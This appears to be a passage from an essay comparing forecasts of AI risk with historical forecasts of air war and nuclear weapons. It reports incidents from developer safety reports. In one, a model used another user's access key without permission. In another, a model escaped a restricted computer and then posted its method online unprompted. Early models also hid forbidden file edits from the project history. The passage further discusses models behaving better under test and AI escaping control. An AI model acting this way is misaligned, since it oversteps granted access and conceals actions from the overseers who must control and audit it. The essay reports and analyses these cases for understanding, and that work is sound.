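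The claim that companies will keep control of AI out of self-interest resembles Bloch's certainty that governments would avoid a ruinous war. The governments of 1914 feared falling behind more than they feared the war. AI companies also have rivals, and a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that customers, courts and insurers punish companies' failures every day, whereas the governments faced no such pressure before they went to war.

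They made one prediction that is easier to check, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what decides those events is unpredictable. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described the best models as approaching the accuracy of superforecasters. That does not refute the prediction, which concerned outperforming people, but the models need little further improvement to match the best human forecasters. There is certainly a limit to how accurate forecasts can be, but nobody knows how far above the best human forecasters it lies.

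Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project answered the essay in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, pointing out that many doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work. Later that year, people from both sides wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more capable systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon, so their dispute is largely about how soon that will happen. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements of this kind come less from technical facts than from assumptions about history, such as whether technologies tend to level off or keep accelerating. Part of this question can now be tested with METR's data.

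### Tests on the systems themselves

Halsbury could not test his calculation about a gas attack on London, and no one can run a trial nuclear war, but AI developers can put a model in a situation that looks dangerous and watch what it does. Some of the most useful evidence comes from their own reports.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's safety report of February 2026, describes a model that lacked permission for a task on a code-sharing site. The model found another user's access key, identified its owner, and used it to finish the task.

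*System Card: Claude Mythos Preview*, from April 2026, describes a more serious case, in which testers asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic also found that early versions had occasionally taken forbidden actions and tried to hide them. In one instance, a model edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history.

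None of this shows that a catastrophe is coming. The testers had asked for the escape, and in the other cases the model was taking a shortcut to a goal people had given it, with no sign of a lasting plan against them. The developers discovered the behavior, and it did little harm. People who write reports also select the most striking incidents, as newspapers did with air raids. Anthropic estimated that the hidden violations occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions.

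The findings count against the claim that AI does only what people ask. Even a rare fault can happen many times if a model is used enough. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that handled 100 million tasks would commit 1,000 violations. Whether any of them could be disastrous depends on what the model can do and what people let it control.

Good test results need the same caution, because a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, overlooked a reaction that made the explosion far larger than they had predicted. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would elsewhere. Still, testing gives AI forecasters a large advantage over those of the 1930s, who had data from sixteen raids and could not run experiments to get more.

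### Autonomy, deterrence and everyday benefits

Somebody has to decide to drop a bomb, and in 1962 and 1983 officers at several points could choose not to pass on an alarm or fire a weapon. An AI system that acts for itself might not need a person to make such decisions, and people worried about AI consider this the most important difference from nuclear weapons. Skeptics think AI is less dangerous, because a hydrogen bomb is deadly as soon as it exists, while a program needs electricity, chips and access to other machines, which people can cut off. The two sides disagree about whether people would notice a problem in time, and whether by then they would depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.

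Deterrence may not carry over to AI either. Brodie expected governments to hold back because they had cities to lose. An AI system has no cities and might survive as copies in many places, so the threat of retaliation might not restrain it. Pessimists add that the leading country in an AI race might hope to win outright, a hope that the threat of nuclear retaliation removed. Others think states can still deter one another. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country control. Governments would then need to know how close a project is, which is much harder than counting missiles. Skeptics of AI catastrophe doubt that deterrence is needed, since they do not expect a system to have aims of its own.

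Unlike a hydrogen bomb, AI also has everyday uses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. Skeptics argue that a pause based on a false alarm would deprive people of medical treatments and higher incomes. They also expect constant use to reveal faults while the faults are still small. Those who fear a catastrophe think the benefits make the danger harder to control, because companies can earn money from each step toward it and millions of users would object to stopping. By contrast, governments gave up very little when they banned atmospheric nuclear tests.
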